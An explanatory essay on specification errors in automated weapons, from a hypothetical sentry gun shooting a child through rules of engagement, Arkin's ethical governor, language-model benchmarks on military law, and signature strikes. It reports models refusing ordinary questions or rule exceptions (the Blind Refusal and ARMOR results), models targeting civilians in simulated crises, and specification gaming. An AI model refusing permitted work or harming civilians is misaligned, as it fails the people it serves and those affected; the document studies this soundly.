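# Specification errors and literal obedience in automated use of force

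## Specification errors and why exact obedience makes them dangerous

An automated weapon is a machine that carries out some of the steps between finding a target and using force on it, without a person performing each one. The US Army fielded one such weapon, the Patriot air defence system, in January 1984 (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Every automated weapon has a controller, the person or body whose intent it is supposed to carry out, such as a commander, a police chief or a government. The machine has no direct access to that intent and runs on rules, criteria or training that people prepared beforehand.

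A specification error is a gap between what the controller wants and the rule, criterion or training goal given to the machine. Literal obedience means following an instruction as stated, even where the person who gave it would plainly not want that. A weapon that literally obeys a faulty specification can harm people nobody meant to harm, even when every part of it works.

Suppose a commander wants to keep attackers away from the fuel at a supply base next to a village. The commander places an automated sentry gun at the edge of the base and orders it to stop anyone who crosses a painted line after the nine o'clock curfew. At twenty past nine, a ball rolls over the line and a seven-year-old runs after it. The camera correctly detects a person, the clock and the map are right, and the gun fires.

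Other failures could have led to the same shot. If the camera had placed the child over the line while she was still two metres short of it, that would be a sensor misreading. If a programmer had mistakenly set the curfew to start at eight and the gun had fired on her at twenty past, that would be a software fault. A soldier who typed in the wrong coordinates for the line would have made an operator's mistake, and an intruder who changed them on purpose would have committed sabotage. Disobedience would require someone to act against a correct instruction, such as a guard who shoots despite orders to hold fire. In all of these cases, the child would live if the system did what the order states. In the original case, doing what the order states means firing on her, so she would be shot even if the hardware, code and crew were perfect.

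Official lists of causes can obscure specification errors. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists reported, named human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the sources of failure. A specification error could count as human error, since a person wrote the rule, but the obvious remedy would then be to retrain or discipline somebody, which leaves the rule unchanged. Whatever the cause, the Pentagon calls the result an unintended engagement. Its definition, which Scharre (2016) quotes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, covers a use of force that damages people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, as well as collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when, against whom and with how much force a unit may act) and the commander's intent allow.

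### What a human guard supplies

A soldier posted at the same line with the same order would almost certainly let the child fetch the ball. The soldier knows what the order is for and that a seven-year-old is no threat to a fuel store. The soldier can also treat the ball and the village behind her as evidence, though the order mentions neither. If the figure is too far away to make out, the soldier can recognize the doubt and shout, wait a few seconds or radio the sergeant. The commander could keep the order short only because soldiers bring this knowledge and judgment with them.

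Context can be hard to read even for people. Ramos (2026) points out in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouched by a roadside could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from behaviour and social cues. Automated systems, in Scharre's account, do exactly what they are programmed to do and cannot use common sense to depart from it. Engineers call such systems brittle, meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Scharre was writing in 2016 about machines that apply pre-programmed criteria, and he allowed that more general AI might one day weigh the wider context, though he expected it to bring other and possibly worse problems. Better perception alone would not save the child at the line. The gun's instructions apply to "anyone", so a camera system that recognises a girl chasing a ball would make no difference unless those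 instructions were changed to take that into account.

Humans also shoot the wrong people. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, and in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains, he authorised fire on the wrong location. Two Rangers were hurt, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. His snipers had reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team had confirmed it, and radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Ramos knew exactly what the operation was for, but he still made the mistake because the evidence in front of him was wrong. He thinks that software able to flag contradictions between sensors might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, based on his experience and an argument about the limits of computation, but he does not compare error rates.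 Scharre notes that some soldiers also commit atrocities deliberately, fully understanding what they are doing.

Because people are also unreliable, the case against literal obedience rests more on how a bad rule spreads. A guard who misjudges a figure in the dark does not cause guards at other posts to misjudge theirs, but a software flaw is likely to be present in every identical system. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. This harm increases with the weapon's speed and the delay before correction, up to a limit set by the ammunition on board.

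Suppose, with made-up numbers, that twelve sentry guns share the curfew rule and a fire drives villagers across the line at every post. Each gun can shoot at a new person every five seconds, and the supervisor needs forty seconds to understand what is happening and shut the guns down. In that time, each gun could shoot at eight people, for a total of 96. If each gun needed the supervisor's approval before each shot, the supervisor could refuse the first request.

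A bad rule is also hard to notice from the control room. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. The aircraft were nearly lost, but no pilot could have missed the failure. A sentry gun that carries out a mistaken order shows normal readings throughout, because it is working as specified.

### From intent to shot

The curfew order was wrong as written, but the commander's intent can also be lost at a later stage. There are six stages from intent to shot: the purpose, the written rule, the measurable criterion, the software or trained model, the operating mode and the supervision.

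The purpose here is to keep attackers from the fuel without harming the village. A commander is likely to leave out the part about the village because it seems too obvious to state. When the purpose is written as an order, a word like "anyone" covers more people than the commander meant. No sensor detects "anyone", so engineers pick a measurable criterion, such as a warm moving shape more than a metre tall. This criterion is a proxy, a stand-in for what the controller cares about, and it fits a child, a cow or a medic running to help as well as it fits a raider.

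Programmers can write the criterion into software or train a model on examples. A model trained only on pictures of adult soldiers may classify every human outline as an adult soldier. Training by reward also risks specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. Whoever sets the operating mode may then leave the gun to fire by itself when the commander assumed it would wait for approval. The choice of mode was a factor in the Patriot shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003. The person supervising the system may also lack the time, information or training to step in. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, concluded that a system with an undertrained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

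These losses survive checking partly because people tend to check each link only against the one before it. The programmer confirms that the code matches the criterion, and the tester confirms that the gun detects shapes of the right height. Both can approve their part without asking whether the commander would want this child shot.

US policy does mention intent. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, calls for weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to break off or get more input from the operator. This guards against a weapon that strays. But a machine can check its behaviour only against constraints it has been given, and the sentry gun met its constraints on place and time.

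### Degrees of human control

How far an error travels down this chain depends a good deal on what the machine does when the human does nothing.

| Degree of control | How a shot comes about | If the human does nothing | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person selects the target and fires | No shot | Manual control |
| Semi-automatic | The machine prepares the engagement; a person authorises it | No shot | Human in the loop; semi-autonomous |
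| Automatic with supervision | The machine selects and fires; a person watches and can halt it | The machine fires | Human on the loop; operator-supervised |
| Fully autonomous | The machine selects and fires; nobody can step in in time | The machine fires | Human out of the loop |

The terms "semi-automatic" and "automatic" come from the Patriot system and have different meanings for rifles. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator who is too confused, distracted or slow to act therefore prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode. Under full autonomy, the controller is protected only by having correctly predicted the machine's behaviour before switching it on.

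The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". On a plain reading, that includes a supervised gun in automatic mode as well as one that nobody is watching. The definition dates from 2023 and may not last, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of the Pentagon directive that contains it.

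The degree of control depends partly on engineering and partly on choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run a whole mission by itself. In 2023 the company's chief executive described an arrangement in which the operator still decided whether to engage each target. The same drone could fit two rows of the table, depending on its settings and the procedures around it.

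Human approval can also become outdated if the situation changes after it is given. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. Under the Pentagon's wording, it is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers each tank the swarm then hunts down.

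### Wiener's warning

The worry about exact obedience is older than any of these weapons. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts with speed. Machines can act faster than people can follow, so people may not understand what a machine has done until long after the task is over, when criticism comes too late to matter. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs.

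He then turned to stories about magic, which he read as stories about literal-minded servants. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy sets an enchanted broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he does not know how to stop it. In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs, a man receives a talisman that grants three wishes, and he asks for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks at the door, and he uses the last wish to send it away. The boy's instruction was fine until the tub was full, and the danger was that he could not stop the broom, whereas the wish for £200 was defective from the start.

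Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere effectively once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His military example was a learning machine trained on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival.

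In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener located the fault in the wish itself, because the father never added the condition that his son should live. He also suggested that such a servant would appeal to the "gadget worshiper", who is delighted to find a subordinate that is efficient, dependable and never talks back. But a guard who talks back by asking whether "anyone" includes children can reveal an error in the order before acting on it.

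Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote a famous checkers-playing program, took the opposite view in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and the intentions it seems to show are its programmer's, "as specified in advance" (the passage is reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel was rejecting the idea that machines have a will of their own, but his description also comes close to stating the problem of specification errors, since a machine that only carries out its programmer's instructions will not supply what the programmer forgot. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged that Wiener's fears had turned out "largely unjustified". That was a fair comment on computing in general up to then, but it tells us less about Wiener's conditional warning, which concerned machines whose actions are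 too fast and too final to correct. When Samuel made this judgment, the Army had not yet fielded Patriot.

In a February 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener told readers to make sure that the criterion for winning a war was what they really wanted and "not a formalization of what you want". This advice is hard to follow because any programmed criterion has to be a formalization of some kind. Wiener saw a partial solution in the way people usually reach their goals, which is by checking progress and changing course. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, they can't correct it along the way, so its designers must foresee every step.

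## Writing rules of engagement that a machine can follow

The sentry gun shot the child because its order covered "anyone". The obvious fix is a better order, and armed forces have long written orders about when to shoot. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference work for military lawyers, describes rules of engagement as commanders' tools for regulating force and says they are based on law, policy and the mission. The law of war protects civilians, hospitals and people who surrender. Policy can make the rules stricter than the law, as when a government puts some lawful targets off limits to avoid widening a conflict. The mission can restrict them further, as when a unit on a training exercise abroad may use force only in self-defence.

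American troops get their rules of engagement in layers. Standing rules dating from 2005 apply to every operation outside US territory, and commanders at each level can add measures for a particular mission. Individual soldiers carry a pocket card, which the handbook advises keeping brief and free of qualifying language where possible. The rules should not include tactics or a long restatement of the law of war. This works for soldiers because they have already trained on those subjects, but a machine given only the card would lack that training.

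### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Under the standing rules, a person can become a target through status or conduct. Status means belonging to a force the US has declared hostile. Troops may attack members of such a force on sight, unless they are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. Anyone else becomes a target only by committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent.

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or people under their protection, or force that directly obstructs their mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Soldiers have to judge imminence from all the facts they know at the time, and under the definition imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". They can recognise a hostile act mostly by seeing what has happened, but to identify hostile intent they have to predict what somebody will do,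 and the definition doesn't list any signs to look for.

Soldiers learn to make this prediction by practising it. In one exercise in the handbook, role players walk up to a checkpoint calmly, become agitated and may eventually open fire, while the squad decides how to respond at each point. At a real checkpoint, soldiers can also test a driver's intent. They use signs, loudspeakers, barricades, laser pointers and warning shots to slow an approaching car, and the driver's reaction is evidence of intent.

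Even trained people disagree about what counts as self-defence. According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), many US soldiers, commanders and military lawyers deploy with an incomplete grasp of self-defence, partly because the definitions in the standing rules are imprecise. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries base self-defence on domestic law and interpret it more narrowly, which limited how their soldiers in Afghanistan could respond to ambiguous threats. An engineer who asks two allied armies at the same base to define hostile intent could therefore get different answers.

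American police work under an even more open test, set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw the queue, hurried out and asked to go to a friend's house instead. A police officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car, and Graham later sued over the force officers used on him. The Court held that courts must judge such claims by "objective reasonableness", from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and without hindsight. The opinion, as Police Magazine quotes it, lists the severity of the crime, any immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the suspect is resisting or fleeing.

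The Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers' *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule* quotes the justices' remark that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) rejected attempts to narrow the inquiry to the moment of the threat and requires courts to look at the "totality of the circumstances". Law360's *Justices Say Context Matters When Evaluating Use Of Force* quotes Justice Kagan's explanation that earlier facts may affect how a reasonable officer understands later ones. This approach lets a court assess a shooting afterwards, but it gives a programmer very little to encode. For example, a program that flagged people who leave shops in a hurry would have flagged Graham too.

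### Rules, standards and purposes

Lawyers would call the *Graham* test a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, defines in advance what counts as a violation. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves that decision to whoever applies it. Rules are easier to predict and check, but they prohibit some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones. Standards can fit each case better if the person applying them has good judgment.

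Software has to turn a standard into rules or into a trained model's output before it can act. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes an attempt to translate the UK Highway Code into logic for self-driving cars. One provision tells drivers to wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off. A learner driver understands this, but the programmers may need to add rules to supply the common sense behind "safe".

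Even a plain rule can depend on judgment. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. He argued that "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes a car, and a penumbra of doubtful cases, such as bicycles and roller skates, that the wording alone does not settle. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to say whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for.

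If Hart is right, a designer could let the machine handle core cases and refer those in the penumbra to a person. Fuller's truck shows the risk in that plan. The child at the painted line was clearly within the core of "anyone", so a gun that referred cases only when a word was doubtful would not have referred hers. Hart could answer that the rule does cover the truck and that an official ought to grant an exception, but the system would still need someone to notice that an exception was needed.

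Armies deal with this problem partly through the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose that lets subordinates act when the plan no longer fits. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to guard a bridge until noon so that an aid convoy can cross, and a flood carries the bridge away at nine. If she knew only that she had to guard the bridge, she would keep her platoon at the ruins. Because she also knows about the convoy, she can secure a ford downstream instead.

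The lieutenant may change the place and the timing, but she may not shoot people whom the rules of engagement protect, even to achieve the operation's purpose. She may always use less force than the rules allow. A designer could likewise let a machine depart from its instructions only to use less force, though it would then sometimes let a real attacker through.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that systems execute rules of engagement, targeting directives and even the commander's intent as clauses that a legal officer has reviewed. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone tests each manoeuvre against its clauses and refuses any that fall outside them, even without a radio link. For some classes of engagement, several officers would each have to approve, so that one compromised component could not release force. But people need the commander's intent most when something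 happens that the planners did not foresee, and a clause written beforehand does not anticipate it either.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers know this difficulty from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions given to an AI with an agreement between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what should happen in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and some things that matter are impossible to describe or verify. Even a simple order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop.

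Their main example is a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. After training, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round it. She assumes an implied term against breaking things, and she knows that her employer, a court or her own conscience might hold her to it. Culture and law supply such terms, so contracts between people can be short.

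Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving the robot a rule about vases, or a general rule to disturb its surroundings as little as possible, would also fail. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is a sacred object and the patients believe that breaking it will hurt their chances. They conclude that a machine needs some way to consult the norms around it, because no designer can program them all in beforehand.

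Soldiers have plenty of this kind of support, including military lawyers, the opinion of their comrades and the threat of a court martial. The comparison with contracts is limited because much of contract theory deals with workers who have their own interests, and a simple sentry gun has none. The gaps in its instructions remain even without a conflict of interest.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write the rules of war into a weapon came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who thinks robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. In 2009 he and two colleagues described a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and any proposal to use lethal force has to pass through it.

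The governor's constraints are records in a database. Each record has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin in the law of war or the rules of engagement, a description for human readers, an on/off switch, and a logical formula. The formula for protecting cultural property, for instance, is true when the system has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. The rules for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

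When the robot proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It converts sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
2. It checks that the system has identified the target with enough certainty. Mission planners set the threshold before the operation.
3. It tests every active prohibition. If a single one applies, it blocks the attack.
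4. It looks for an obligation to attack. If none applies, it blocks the attack as well.
5. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for a combination that destroys the target with acceptable harm to civilians and buildings. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

Leaving aside certainty and proportionality, the logic for a proposed attack $a$ is

$$\text{permit}(a) \iff \big(\forall c \in C_F: \neg c(a)\big) \wedge \big(\exists c \in C_O: c(a)\big)$$

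where $C_F$ is the set of active prohibitions and $C_O$ the set of active obligations. In words, no prohibition may apply and at least one obligation must. A blocked attack also produces a report of the constraint responsible, so that the robot or its operator can plan again.

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The drone was obligated to engage enemy convoys, and the governor found a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and the scale of acceptable damage were hypothetical.

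Requiring an obligation makes refusal the default, which is an advantage over the sentry gun. But the design depends on what the machine can perceive. The group described accurate target identification, with a reliable measure of uncertainty, as a major assumption of the research, and expected it to become possible eventually. The governor has a branch for enemies who have surrendered or been wounded, which sends friendly forces an instruction to take them prisoner, but something else has to recognise the surrender first.

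*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces later work on engines that simulate the consequences of an action before allowing it, formal verification of a governor's decisions, and hybrids that combine learned risk assessment with symbolic rules. Formal verification can prove that a governor applies its constraints correctly, but it cannot show that those constraints match what the commander wanted. The programmer's and tester's checks on the sentry gun had the same limit.

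### An order for the perimeter

Suppose the commander of the fuel base replaces the curfew order with a better one: "stop people who show hostile intent near the perimeter". An engineer has to turn this into conditions that a governor like Arkin's can test. All the numbers here are made up. The gun has an obligation to fire when three conditions hold together:

- **Place:** a person is within 50 metres of the fence.
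- **Weapon:** the camera software is at least 80% confident that the person is carrying a firearm.
- **Warning:** ten seconds after a loudspeaker order to leave, the person is still within the 50 metres.

Any one of three prohibitions blocks the shot:

- **Surrender:** the person's hands are both empty and above the shoulders.
- **Wounded:** the person is lying down and has not moved for ten seconds.
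- **Friendly:** the person carries a radio beacon that returns the day's code.

The engineer has translated "stop" as "shoot", because shooting is what the gun can do, although "stop" could also mean shout at, block or detain. The commander may not notice this choice. Under these conditions, the gun would still not fire at the child with the ball, who carries no weapon, but it would fire at five other people.

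| Case | What is happening | Condition that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | A fighter walks to the gate holding out his rifle by the barrel to hand it over | Surrender | It requires two empty, raised hands |
| Wounded person | A fighter with shattered legs drags himself towards the fence for help, his rifle still on his back | Wounded | It covers only people who lie still |
| Farmer with a tool | A man hoes his field 40 metres from the fence and ignores a loudspeaker he hears every day | Weapon | The software is 84% confident that the hoe is a rifle |
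| Deaf person | A hunter carries a shotgun home along the fence and does not hear the order | Warning | It treats a lack of response as defiance |
| Friendly patrol | Soldiers return to the gate with a flat beacon battery | Friendly | It treats a missing signal as proof that nobody friendly is there |

The gun fires in all five cases, but the sensors make an error only in the farmer's. In the other four, the camera, beacon receiver and clock work correctly, and the condition is a poor substitute for what the commander meant. A sentry who suspected that the hunter had not heard could flash a light at him. The wounded fighter is a harder case even for a person, because the law protects him only if he has stopped fighting, and a man who crawls towards a fuel store with a rifle may still be fighting.

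Each repair has a drawback. Raising the weapon threshold to 95% would spare the farmer, but it might also miss a raider whose rifle is half hidden under a coat. If one raised hand counted as surrender, attackers could walk up to the fence with one hand in the air. A longer warning would not help the hunter, who cannot hear it, and an attacker who runs at five metres a second already covers the 50 metres in the ten seconds allowed. The commander could drop intent as a criterion and let the gun fire only at people who are shooting at the base. That would spare all five, but it would give every attacker the first shot. Or the gun could use the same conditions to alert a guard, who would decide whether to fire.

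### Language models as interpreters

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing before large language models were in wide use. These models learn from human writing, including writing about what people expect of each other, so they might supply some of the missing context. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with everyday rules, including the ban on vehicles in a park. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to keep noisy animals from disturbing customers. A quiet guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, and a squawking parrot does the reverse. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models judged whether each visitor had broken the rule. Wording and purpose both affected the judgments of the people and of every model, including in scenarios written after the models' training data ended.

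That is good evidence against the idea that machines must always read rules literally, but a model may understand an exception and still not act on it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this often did not change their answer. Refusing to help someone dodge a rule is much less dangerous than firing a gun, but a weapon that recognised an exception and followed its rule anyway would have killed the child.

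Different models can also apply the same written rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models applied 56 written rules to a set of test scenarios. For 20 of the rules, at least one model differed from the rest in more than half of the scenarios. An army that replaced one model with another could therefore change how its rules of engagement are applied without changing their wording. The operator might not notice, because a model can choose one reading of a contested term without showing the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this risk in legal interpretation.

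How well models seem to know military rules depends heavily on what a test asks. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions from US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and tested 21 models on them. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. Some models refused to answer questions about when weapons may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" set off their safety filters.

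A high score here shows knowledge of the text more than the ability to apply it. One question describes a strike likely to kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. The right answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can select that answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would have to do.

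Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to that judgment. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked for a course of action. Military law experts wrote checklists for the legal issues, and three language models marked the answers by majority vote. Compliance with the law of war ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Models that identified more legal constraints broke fewer of them, and Li and colleagues concluded that most violations came from failing to notice a constraint. The pattern fits that explanation but does not prove it, since larger models are probably better at both identifying constraints and obeying them. The three judges were among the nine models tested, so each helped mark its own answers.

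Model size matters because a sentry gun may have to run its model on board. The small models took about 27 to 31 seconds per decision at full precision, far longer than the ten seconds in the perimeter order. Compressing them saved some time but worsened their performance. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and it still needed about 17 seconds per decision.

Models do much better when a request is openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models act as military decision-makers in 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from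 16.7% to 66.7%. Current models may well do better than these older ones. But nobody tells the gun that the man by the fence is a farmer, so the perimeter cases are more like Drinkall's simulations than the openly unlawful prompts.

A stronger model might not save him either. If its only input is the camera software's report of an armed man who has ignored a warning, it can interpret the order correctly and still recommend firing. To do better, it would need images of the field and the hoe, or at least data on how often the software mistakes a hoe for a rifle.

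## Choosing measurable signs of a target: from signature strikes to AI target lists

In wars against insurgents, membership of an armed group is often what makes a person a target. A rifle can be recognised by its shape in camera images, but membership has no visible shape, so a fighter at home in ordinary clothes looks like his neighbour.

Membership depends on what somebody does for the group over time. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives examples of what analysts weigh, such as whether a person does work like a soldier's, gives or carries out orders within the group, or has done things that show real integration into it. Sensors and wiretaps pick up which phones call each other, where a phone is overnight, who belongs to a chat group and what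 passes under a drone. No sensor measures what a person does for the group, so anyone who wants to find members in bulk has to pick a proxy from data like these.

Suppose an army decides that frequent calls to a known commander mark a person as one of his fighters. His fighters do call him, but so do his brother, his dentist and the man who sells him petrol. The sign also becomes less accurate over time. If the commander gives his old phone to his daughter, her school friends start to look like fighters. And once he learns that the army is watching calls, he can send his orders by messenger, which removes his fighters from the data but leaves the civilians who still call him.

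A test on last year's data will not reveal these last two problems. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who argues that a battlefield always contains more variety than the sample engineers use to build and check a system.

### Why a good detector can produce a bad list

Even an accurate proxy produces many wrong flags when real targets are rare. The result depends on three numbers: the base rate $\pi$, which is the share of real targets among everyone the system observes; the detection rate $s$, the share of real targets that it flags; and the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of everyone else that it flags. The share of flagged people who are real targets is

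$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

In a hypothetical territory of 2 million people, 30,000 belong to an armed group, so $\pi$ is 1.5%. A system flags 90% of the members and only 1% of everyone else. That puts 27,000 members on the list, along with 19,700 of the other 1,970,000 people, so only 58% of the people on the list are members. An officer who hears that the system is wrong about one civilian in a hundred would probably expect a much more accurate list.

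| Made-up case | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 27,000 | 19,700 | 58% |
| Half as many members | 13,500 | 19,850 | 40% |
| False-alarm rate of 2% | 27,000 | 39,400 | 41% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.15% | 27,000 | 2,955 | 90% |

The second row could describe the same territory a few months into a war. If half the members have died or fled and the civilians are still there, the list becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed the software.

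### Signature strikes

The United States used proxies to choose whom to kill before machine learning played much part in the process. In a "signature strike", a drone attacks people whose identities are unknown but whose behaviour fits a pattern that officials associate with militants, whereas a "personality strike" targets a particular person whose identity the operators believe they know. The Intercept (2014), citing reporting by Steve Coll in *The New Yorker*, traces signature strikes in Pakistan to 2008. Under rules that President George W. Bush and his CIA director introduced that year, operators could fire at armed men of military age who were involved in suspicious activity, without knowing who they were.

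Signature strikes came to make up most of the drone campaign, according to an article by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, summarised in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012). Heller cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organisers whose identities the US could have known beforehand. He also cites an official who revealed in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes had. This favours the signatures, but to judge them one would also need to know how many people on no list died in the same strikes.

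The government did not publish its signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the examples that officials gave to reporters, most of them anonymously. For Pakistan they included:

- assembling a car bomb, or possessing explosives;
- attending a training camp, or travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound;
- riding in a convoy that looked like that of a fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leader;
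- "consorting with known militants";
- getting into pickup trucks while armed and heading for the Afghan border.

Some of these signs are much more reliable than others. Assembling a car bomb has a very low false-alarm rate as a sign because few innocent people do it. Armed men in a pickup truck could be fighters, guards, smugglers or wedding guests. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40", which is the loosest version. The rules in Yemen were reportedly stricter, and officials there usually cited a plot against Americans.

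Officials told reporters that the intelligence drew on days of drone surveillance and other sources, and one said in 2010 that the CIA made sure the targets' actions over time had made the threat obvious. Watching for days does help distinguish a training camp from a wedding party, which soon disperses. Heller concluded that some signature strikes clearly comply with the law's requirement to distinguish fighters from civilians, while others break it or would need evidence about the target that the US was unlikely to have before the attack.

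Any judgment of whether the signatures worked also depends on how the government counted the dead. The *New York Times*, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012), reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials called this simple logic about who is likely to be in such places. But this rule records a strike on the wrong group of men as a success, so the agency cannot learn that it chose a bad signature. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that one set of documents, which acknowledged a single civilian death, was plausible only if officials had counted this way.

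The government denied the reported rule four years later. The ODNI summary states that men of military age may be non-combatants and that the US does not treat all such men near a target as combatants. Its range for non-combatant deaths also includes people for whom there is too little evidence to call them combatants, which is the reverse of the reported rule. For 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015 outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, it gives 2,372 to 2,581 combatant deaths and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. By this count, non-combatants were between 2% and 5% of the dead. Estimates by non-governmental organisations for the same period ranged from just over 200 non-combatant deaths to just over 900. ODNI attributed the difference to intelligence that outsiders lack and to misinformation spread by terrorist groups. The figures do not show how well signatures performed, because they combine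 signature strikes with strikes on identified people.

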